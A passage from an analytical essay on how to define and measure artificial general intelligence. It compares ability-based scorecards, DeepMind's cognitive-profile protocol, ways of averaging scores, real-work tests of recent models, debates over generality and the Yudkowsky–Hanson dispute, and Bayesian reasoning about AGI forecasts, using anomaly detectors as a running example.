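| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tests are easy for people. GPT-5 earned no points for memory storage, which an assessor might check by telling the system something and asking about it the next day. It also earned none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts, and it failed a card-sorting test, worth one point, in which the system has to infer an unstated rule from being told whether each choice was right.

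These scores are out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out the unstated rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026, so it would probably pass the card-sorting test. Memory is harder to judge, because current systems remember largely by writing notes. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman treated the method as a detail and said that notes had gone "unreasonably far". A person with amnesia could also use good notes to tell you what you discussed yesterday, but a psychologist would still diagnose amnesia.

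Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also leaves open whether a system passes if it shows an ability only when somebody prompts it.

This framework includes anomaly detection as a small part of vision. Perception is worth four of the 100 points, and its five skills include finding what is odd in a picture and judging whether a video clip is physically plausible. Anodot's detector could do neither, because both require recognising what the pictures show. Even a perfect detector of visual anomalies would have only a small part of what this definition requires for AGI.

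### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that earlier tests do not cover all of human cognition or compare machines with people carefully enough. Their 2026 framework lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

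They propose a three-step protocol:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers, and should vary in difficulty and format. An independent party should check the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
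3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

If 1,000 adults take the memory tests and a system beats 620 of them, it scores 62% for memory. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median on any of the ten faculties to struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each. Even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further checks, because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

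Whether a system counts as "human-level" can depend on which people it is compared with. Levels of AGI uses skilled adults, while this protocol uses a cross-section of the population. A model that drafts contracts might do better than 95% of the cross-section but only 30% of lawyers, so it would be human-level compared with the population but not compared with lawyers.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system together with its built-in tools, since companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They accept that the harness then affects the score. They also warn that tools can change what a test measures. A test of historical knowledge, for example, becomes a test of searching if the system can search the internet.

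The paper contains only hypothetical profiles. It reports large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so nobody could have reliably completed a full profile when the paper appeared in March 2026.

### The profile of an anomaly detector

So many entries in a detector's profile are empty that we can sketch it roughly without the full protocol. The profile here is based on the designs of Anodot's product and HTM, not on a comparison with people.

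| Faculty | What the detector has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Takes in streams of numbers | Sight, hearing, reading |
| Generation | Produces scores and alerts | Language, speech, physical action |
| Attention | Responds to sudden changes; never tires | Any sense of which changes matter to a goal |
| Learning | Learns normal patterns and, in Anodot's case, which metrics go wrong together | Concepts, language, learning from rewards or by watching others |
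| Memory | Keeps a summary of past readings and lets old patterns fade | Facts about the world, memories of particular events |
| Reasoning | Nothing | Drawing conclusions, explaining observations |
| Metacognition | HTM tracks its own prediction errors | Knowledge of its limits |
| Executive functions | Nothing | Goals, plans, switching between tasks |
| Problem solving | Nothing | Finding and fixing the cause of a fault |
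| Social cognition | Nothing | Understanding people |

Anodot's detector has its strongest claim in attention. Burnell and colleagues include turning toward changes in the environment as part of attention, and the detector can watch far more metrics than any person could. But their protocol calls for varied tasks, and the detector would not notice a knock at the door or a misspelled word on a page, so its score for attention as a whole would be low.

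The entry for metacognition is generous to HTM. HTM compares its recent errors with its usual ones, which resembles the error monitoring in DeepMind's list, but it treats a run of bad predictions as evidence about the server and cannot tell whether its own model was at fault.

The detector gets no credit for reasoning because Burnell and colleagues do not normally count automatic pattern matching as reasoning. It would probably score below the human median on all ten faculties, even though it is far better than any person at one narrow skill.

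### How averaging decides the verdict

A profile of ten scores does not give a yes-or-no answer, so people combine the scores, and their choice of method can reverse a ranking. The table shows four ways to combine the scores of three invented systems.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five abilities, 0% on five | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
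| 45% on all ten | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 90% on nine abilities, 10% on one | 82 | 72 | 50 | 10 |

The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. With the arithmetic mean, the half-blank system ties with the evenly mediocre one. If only the lowest score counts, the mediocre system beats the one that is excellent at nine of the ten abilities.

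Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this lets strengths hide a missing ability on which others depend. Someone who cannot hold a thought in mind, for example, will reason badly whatever else they can do. Fourati uses a formula that includes several kinds of average:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for n abilities. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. Lower values of p give low scores more weight. Fourati's coherence score is the average of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

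| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 24 |

Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table of abilities. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati got 16% by replacing every zero with a millionth of full marks, which kept the calculation from breaking down. A replacement value a thousand times smaller would have given a geometric mean of about 8%. Using 1% of full marks would have given about 39% and raised the coherence score from 24% to roughly 36%. Nobody can measure a memory precisely enough to choose between these replacement values, so the coherence score is much less exact than the figure of 24% suggests.

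One weak ability also dominates the stricter averages. Fourati considered a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scored 30% on memory storage instead of 0%. This change would raise the arithmetic mean by three points and the geometric mean from zero to about 54%.

Fourati supports the coherence score by noting that GPT-5's 24% was close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's difficulty depends on which puzzles its designers chose, and later models have scored nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-2.

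Deaf people are also a counterexample to the strict averages. They obviously have general intelligence, but a deaf person would score close to zero for auditory processing and so have a geometric mean near zero. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by making hearing one part of perception and accepting that a system may not need every sense. How a tester divides up the abilities can therefore matter as much as how the tester averages them. No single formula can distinguish a gap that may be harmless, such as a missing sense, from one that is not, such as an inability to learn or plan.

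### Valuable work and ten difficult tasks

OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Scores for separate abilities cannot show whether a system meets this definition, and Hendrycks and colleagues state that theirs do not directly predict automation. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and much valuable work is physical. An advantage of this definition is that employers have a strong reason to find out whether a system meets it.

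Gary Marcus, the psychologist who disputed that AlphaZero started from a blank slate, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage instead listed ten specific and very different tasks. According to the AGI Society, they agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

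Counting successes is another way to combine results. A system can meet the eight-out-of-ten rule despite two complete failures, which a geometric mean would not allow, but it gets no credit for nearly succeeding.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence. The objection is fair if a system must pass to count as AGI, since hardly any human could do eight of the ten. But Marcus and Brundage offered success as strong evidence of AGI, so a system could fail and still be AGI.

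### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, September 3. According to Axios's *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met their definition. He told Stratechery that AGI was "almost this blurry thing" and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

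On Sunday, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's Texas campus. Huang's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence for his claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

Huang had also said in March that AGI "has already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’*). That month, the leading language models were still failing almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games. His March claim and the claim that AGI arrived with Astra cannot both be true.

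Marcus replied to the September post by saying that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that Astra would surely fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought OpenAI's own definitions counted against the claim.

#### The AGI Society's comparison

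On September 10 the AGI Society compared the evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, including Turing's imitation game and Steve Wozniak's challenge to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. For some of the tests, including Turing's, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models.

The available results were impressive but uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

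These percentages do not show how Astra compares with people. Hardly anyone could solve the FrontierMath problems, while many office workers can use the programs in OSWorld. A score of 72.6% on OSWorld might therefore be a worse result, relative to people, than a much lower score on FrontierMath. DeepMind's protocol would solve this problem by having people take the same tests.

The Society also distinguished Astra's abilities from the combined abilities of OpenAI's systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The proof is relevant to how far OpenAI's systems had come, but producing it counts as the internal model's ability rather than Astra's.

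A single index can hide uneven abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led in mathematics with a record 170, while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

Whether Brockman and Huang were right depends on the criterion. Under Levels of AGI, Astra was at least an Emerging AGI, like its predecessors, and the dispute is over whether it had reached the Competent level. Its results make that plausible, but the published scores did not include the comparison with skilled adults needed to settle the question. The economic definition requires evidence about work.

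### Testing models on real work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why benchmarks can mislead. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to distinguish models from each other rather than to compare them with people, and they choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers may also train their models for the test. Real work requires finding the relevant context, using several tools and judging what a good result would look like.

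In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the work by the standards it applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. Two of the Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

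The test covers one small organisation, and all of its tasks are the kind of computer work that should suit language models. Models would presumably do worse at plumbing or nursing, so the result is stronger evidence against the claim that they already outperform people at most valuable work. But a model can fall short of an employee's standard and still be very useful. Fable's average also rose by 17 points between the two versions, which were about a month apart in Epoch's reports, so the conclusion could change quickly.

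Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI more narrowly, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and reached a similar view. Mollick judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". Its remaining gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple mistakes or made-up facts. Mollick's definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

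### Is generality the right goal?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that all these criteria set the wrong goal. They say people seem general because we judge generality by what people can do. Evolution made us good at moving, seeing and planning but did not prepare us for chess. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human player ever, yet ordinary chess programs beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

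They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which means AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do and can also do important things people cannot. They would judge a system mainly by how quickly it adapts to a new task. A developer could then build many specialists instead of one system that does everything. Since computing power is limited, they expect a system that specializes in a few tasks to outperform one that covers many.

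Some evidence supports this. Gato, for example, was weaker at Atari games than a network of the same size trained only on them. But tasks do not always compete for resources. When Huan and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, it also improved at coding and science. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, but this argument is less convincing because an AGI would face only real problems.

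Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that the claim about people confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. They argued that a human brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can calculate. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

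That answer works against Hassabis and Musk, but it only slightly weakens the ability-based criteria. Hendrycks and colleagues and DeepMind's researchers chose human breadth as their target, and they can test for it even if "general" isn't the ideal word. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a field should name its goal accurately and that imitating people is too modest. This is a good reason to value abilities that people lack, but it doesn't justify abandoning tests of human abilities.

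Adaptation speed is easier to measure than performance at everything, but someone still has to decide which tasks are "important". That list is as open-ended as the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition of AGI. The choice of tasks matters because a system can adapt quickly within a narrow range. An anomaly detector, for example, adapts to a new data stream within weeks and without help, but it can't adapt to any other kind of task.

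#### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would keep the concept of generality and drop that of intelligence. They found that language models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles poorly predicted which models people preferred and how well the models performed on practical tasks. They see no need to assume that a single hidden quality called intelligence explains success, or that any fixed list of tasks captures it. Their account of generality starts with a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from some range.

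An average alone is not enough, because one system may fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails easy ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore arrange tasks by difficulty and measure how widely a system's successes are spread. If ψ(h) is its success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success, the spread S is given by

S² = Σ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h)

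and their measure of generality is 1/S. (They use an integral where this version has a sum.) The table applies it to three invented systems and four levels of difficulty.

| System | Levels it solves | Average success | Spread | Generality, 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 and 2 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Erratic | 1 and 4 | 50% | 2.12 | 0.47 |
| Complete | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 100% | 2.24 | 0.45 |

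The measure rightly separates the steady system from the erratic one. But it gives the lowest generality to the system that solves everything, because its successes cover the widest range of difficulty. A program that solved only the easiest tasks would score highest. The spread is therefore useful for comparing systems with similar averages, but it cannot measure progress by itself.

Dhar and colleagues also leave the choice of Q to the tester. A good anomaly detector is one of the most general systems available if Q consists of time series to monitor, but its expected performance is close to zero if Q consists of everything an office worker does in a week.

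## Deciding whether more generality means AGI is closer

Chollet's definition and DeepMind's cognitive profiles rate a system as it is now. They leave open whether a gain in generality is a reason to expect AGI sooner. Someone who calls a general learner "progress" may mean that AGI will need such a learner as a component, that developing its method further will lead to AGI, or that its success is evidence about when AGI will come. An argument for one of these claims may not support the other two.

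### Noticing the unexpected as a part of intelligence

The case for including the anomaly detector as a part comes from research into why AI programs break so easily. Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis argued in 2005 that programs break because they carry on as before when something goes wrong. In their remedy, the metacognitive loop, the program notes when events differ from its expectations, assesses what kind of problem it has, and guides itself to a response.

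In one experiment, their group had programs learn where to find rewards in a small grid, then switched the rewards around. An ordinary learner was slow to stop returning to the old spot. A version with the loop recovered faster. It compared the rewards it was getting with those it expected, and could respond by exploring more or, if the results were bad enough, by discarding what it had learned and starting again.

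DARPA, the American military's research agency, took up the same problem in 2019 with a programme named SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty). Ted Senator, who ran it, gave the example of a chess game whose rules change halfway through. Teams built agents for settings such as Monopoly and a version of Minecraft. Evaluators then changed something without warning and measured whether the agents noticed and how well they kept playing.

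An anomaly detector performs only the first step of the loop and leaves the other two to its users. Anderson and Perlis also wanted a program to monitor its own performance, whereas Anodot's detector monitors its customers' businesses. HTM comes closer because it tracks its own prediction errors, but it responds to them only by raising an alert.

A general intelligence probably needs to notice the unexpected, but it is less clear that anyone has to build an anomaly detector for it in advance. In one set of tests, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code while it played games. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a small anomaly detector for that game, a program that compared its predictions with what happened. If more general systems can write such detectors when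 they need them, perfecting the detectors beforehand does little to bring AGI closer.

### Will the method scale?

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, became one of its best-known critics. In 1960 he gave the example of the sentence "The box was in the pen," in a story about a child who finds a missing toy box. Readers know the pen is a playpen, because a toy box will not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a translation program would need an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge to work this out, and that supplying that knowledge was out of the question.

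He also warned that AI researchers tended to assume that once a computer could do something a little, getting it to do it well was only a matter of more technical work. He thought the first step was often much shorter than the work that remained.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers in general commit what he called the first-step fallacy. They imagine a continuous path from their first programs to human-level intelligence, so they count any improvement as progress along it. Dreyfus credited his brother Stuart with comparing this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four fallacies in AI, and the first was a version of this one, the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She argued that when people see a machine do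 something amazing in one area, they assume the field is closer to general AI. Both Dreyfus and Mitchell expected common sense to be the obstacle.

The tree-climbing analogy challenges the inference that more generality means AGI is closer, but it does not show that any particular method will fail. We know that climbing trees cannot get us to the moon because we know how rockets work, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what general intelligence requires.

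Bar-Hillel turned out to be partly right. Today's language models handle his sentence about the pen easily, so he was wrong that no program could. But to get there, researchers had to replace the hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules of 1950s translation programs with networks that learn from enormous amounts of text. Someone who had called the early programs a first step toward good translation would have been right to expect good translation but wrong about the method that would produce it.

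#### Generality in degrees

One reply to Dreyfus and Mitchell is that narrow and general intelligence do lie on a continuum. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo. Deep Blue could not play even simple board games other than chess. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm broke records in chess, and the same approach did well at Atari games. Neither program could buy milk from a shop, but AlphaGo's method was clearly more general.

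The essay also describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can get to places she has never been and could help plan another town's streets. On this account, a system should be judged by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows.

An anomaly detector's breadth is more like Alice's. Installing it in another business is like moving Alice to another town, where she will memorise another set of routes. So even if generality comes in degrees, a system can cover more domains without becoming much more general. *If Anyone Builds It* also concedes that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Without one, we can often tell which of two systems is more general, but not how close either is to human breadth.

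#### Moving the goalposts

Critics of AI also have a record of dismissing a success once a machine achieves it. Forrester, a consultancy, accuses independent critics of doing this after Astra.

Sometimes it is right to drop a test after a machine passes it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Its win showed that a program can play chess at that level without general intelligence, so people had good reason to stop treating chess as a test of it.

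The accusation is fairer when a critic never questioned the test before a machine passed it and can't explain how the machine passed without the ability being tested. It fits Marcus poorly. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance and was pleased that it builds symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he had spent nearly a decade urging researchers to pursue. He questioned how robust this ability would be in open-ended, real-world tasks.

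#### What scaling a detector would do

A method's history gives some indication of whether it will scale. DeepMind's game-playing programs expanded to new domains over several years, and MuZero needed less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero. As language models grew, they became able to do new kinds of tasks, including many they had not been separately trained for. This was possible partly because the answer to almost any intellectual task can be written as text.

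A detector returns a score for how unusual something is. With more data and a larger network, its scores may become more accurate, as OutFormer's did, but a score cannot express a diagnosis or a plan. To produce either, somebody would have to change what the system outputs and what it trains on, which would make it a different method. Neither Anodot nor HTM developed in that direction. The claim that a detector will scale to AGI therefore faces another objection besides the first-step one, because nothing in the detector's design suggests how it would come to perform a second kind of task.

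### What AlphaGo Zero showed

A debate about AlphaGo Zero best illustrates the third kind of claim. DeepMind announced this program, which preceded AlphaZero and played only Go, in October 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist, had been arguing since 2008 over whether one AI system might suddenly improve until it outstripped everything else in the world, an event they called "foom". They disagreed about whether AlphaGo Zero was evidence for it.

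Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that more general learning systems were progress toward AGI. As he understood Hanson's position, an AI's architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge and the many special-purpose components that companies across the economy would supply. He took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against this. It used one neural network, four specialised processors and no human games, and after three days of playing against itself it was better than any person. DeepMind had built a stronger program by discarding the Go tactics people had developed over centuries.

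Yudkowsky also pointed to how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that their makers lost interest in the contest, all without any program improving itself. He acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise endlessly. But he argued that if progress had to be slow and specific to each domain, there should not have been such a rapid advance even in a narrow field.

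Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that outperform people at tasks in many fields. A short program can sort a list faster than any person, and linear regression predicts better than people do in many areas. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool and saw no reason to think it was the last one needed for AGI, or close to the last.

His experience with software suggested that most real problems need complicated combinations of simple tools, and that managing this complexity is harder than finding the right tools. He thought progress had been slow when averaged over all the work in the economy, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. The best evidence would be how complex a system must be to be both strong and broad. The human brain was arguably one such system, and future AI systems might be others.

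Hanson's argument applies almost unchanged to an anomaly detector. Like sorting and regression, anomaly detection is a simple tool that beats people at one task in many fields, and such tools have existed for a long time.

#### Later results

Language models are now the broad systems that Hanson was waiting for, and some of the evidence from them favours Yudkowsky. After GPT-3 appeared, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on Yudkowsky's post that much the same argument applied to GPT-3 and its predecessor. He pointed out that an off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power had beaten all sorts of more specialised programs without extra training for their tasks. Yudkowsky later wrote that general systems had needed even simpler designs than he had expected.

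Hanson had also spoken well of Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Cyc never came close to what language models can do. His estimate of centuries also looks far too long given the results of 2026.

Other results favour Hanson. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human knowledge, language models learn from more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. Companies have settled on similar designs, and improvements spread between them. Within three months of Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 games, two rival companies had models with similar scores. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that one small team would find the right design and pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Computing power also mattered more than Yudkowsky had expected.

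The difference between a learning procedure and a trained system partly explains this split result. Yudkowsky was largely right that a simple procedure could achieve a lot. Hanson was also largely right that a broad system would contain a lot of accumulated detail, although a program could learn that detail from text without anyone writing it in.

### One compact algorithm or many narrow ones

This exchange rests on a question about what general intelligence is made of. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* describes two possible answers. General intelligence could be compact, meaning that a single algorithm works efficiently on most real-world problems, or it could be an ensemble of many narrow problem-solvers, together with something that chooses between them, combines them and perhaps creates new ones as needed. According to the essay, the truth is likely to be somewhere between the two,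 though probably closer to one of them.

If intelligence is compact, getting better at prediction in one domain should reliably help in others, including new ones. If it is an ensemble, a system has to learn each domain more or less separately. An improvement would therefore help much more broadly if intelligence is compact, so according to the essay, AI should advance faster in that case.

The human brain provides evidence for both specialised machinery and flexible learning. Damage to one region of the brain can leave a person unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and in rare cases the reverse happens. Babies of six months distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. Both findings suggest specialised machinery, even within vision. But in people born blind, the area that normally handles sight can take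 part in reading braille or hearing words. Numenta hoped to copy that flexibility with a compact algorithm, HTM, which it claimed was universal.

The transfer experiments with language models also gave mixed results. The improvement in coding and science from training on mathematics is consistent with a compact algorithm, but the poor transfer to logic and puzzles is consistent with an ensemble.

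Astra's behaviour in the maze game is hard to classify because it solved the game with a collection of narrow programs, all written by one network. Claude did something similar when it wrote anomaly detectors for Berghaus. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* allows an ensemble to generate its specialists on the fly, and such an ensemble is hard to distinguish from a compact intelligence that writes software. The practical question is whether the system has to learn each new field from scratch before it can write specialists for it. Astra evidently did not have to for these games, but how far that extends is unknown.

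If intelligence is an ensemble of many parts, a good anomaly detector might be one of them, but many others would still have to be built, and coordinating them is a hard problem. If intelligence comes from one compact, universal learning algorithm, the detector matters only if it uses that algorithm. HTM has shown little sign of being that algorithm, and Anodot's collection of statistical models was never a candidate.

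### How far a forecast should move

A result is evidence that AGI is near only if it is more likely when AGI is near than when it is not. Bayes' rule turns this into a number. Let p be a forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive by some date, under a fixed definition. Let a be the probability of seeing the result if that is true, and b the probability of seeing it if that is false. After the result comes in, the forecast should be

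pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table uses invented figures to compare an expected result with a surprising one.

| Forecast beforehand | After a result with a = 0.95 and b = 0.90 | After a result with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 51% | 75% |
| 80% | 81% | 92% |

For a forecaster who starts at 50%, only the ratio of a to b affects the answer. The first calculation is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%, and the second is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The first result was more likely than the second if AGI is near, but it was almost as likely if AGI is far off, so it barely changes the forecast.

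A working anomaly detector resembles the first result. We should expect good detectors to exist whether AGI is two years away or fifty. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control for the American telephone system, began to plot factory measurements on charts with limits three standard deviations from the average. When a point fell outside the limits, staff looked for a cause. The method didn't depend on what the measurements meant, and it spread to many industries. People therefore had a fairly general way to detect anomalies for about a century before anyone declared that AGI had arrived. Today's detectors are much better, but kNN's results against OutFormer show how well simple rules can still perform.

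With the same invented figures, a failure would be more informative than a success. The probability that the detector fails would be 0.05 if the forecast is right and 0.10 if it is wrong, so a failure would lower a 50% forecast to 33%. If nobody could get a program to detect a collapse in a shop's sales, that would be surprising and a bad sign for machine learning generally. But sellers announce successes, and everyone expected the detector to work.

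Counting domains can also mislead a forecaster. Suppose a company announces that its detector works in ten industries. A forecaster who treated these as ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, would raise a 50% forecast to 63%. But a detector that has worked in nine industries will very probably work in a tenth, whether or not AGI is near, so the ten results are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

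Clear transfer from detecting faults to diagnosing them would justify a larger change, because it would be surprising, and it would be more likely if broad transfer were becoming easy.

#### Astra as a surprising result

Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the second column. Astra needed fewer actions than people did, contrary to what ARC Prize predicted before the launch. A failed prediction like this is good evidence because the people who made it could not adjust it after seeing the result.

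Chollet also moved his AGI forecast earlier after finding progress to be twice as fast as he had predicted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He has long criticized claims that skill amounts to intelligence, so he was not inclined to shorten his forecast.

How much the forecast should change depends on how else Astra could have succeeded. If OpenAI had trained it on many similar games, a high score would be fairly likely even with AGI far off. In the invented example, raising b from 0.2 to 0.4 to reflect this cuts the new forecast from 75% to 60%. The change should also depend on which model Astra is compared with. Pixel Magazine gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2% on the games. Astra roughly doubled that on the standard harness, a much smaller gain than it made over OpenAI's previous model.

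### What forecasters have done with generality

Forecasters have sometimes written generality into the definition of what they are predicting. In Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, generality is a condition for the answer. Manifold's question of the same name copies the criteria in full. One system has to do all of the following:

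- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to unmask it
- assemble a scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

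It must also be a "single unified software system". This requirement is meant to rule out a set of specialised programs merely packaged together. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress while it builds the car. An ensemble might still qualify if its parts were integrated well enough to do this.

An easier companion question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), shows what the condition rules out. Blockchain.News's *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) describes a February 2026 post in which Ethan Mollick counted three of the question's four requirements as met. By his count, GPT-3 had passed a test of working out what pronouns refer to, GPT-4 had scored well enough on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and GPT-4.5 had passed a weak Turing test,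 which left only a classic Atari game. A later language model could presumably pass the first three tests, but the same system would also have to play the game, so a specialist Atari player would not help.

The table gives the median forecasts for both questions at three dates.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
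| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In July 2026, both questions were still open, and half of the Metaculus forecasts for general AI fell between March 2028 and October 2036. These figures predate Astra. The median had moved back by almost a year in the autumn of 2025, then forward by two and a half years.

Earlier forecasts on the weaker question moved much further. According to The Decoder, the community's forecast was 2050 in early 2020 and at one point fell to January 2026, which has passed. Forecasters as a group can recognise progress too slowly and later overcorrect.

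#### Different targets, different dates

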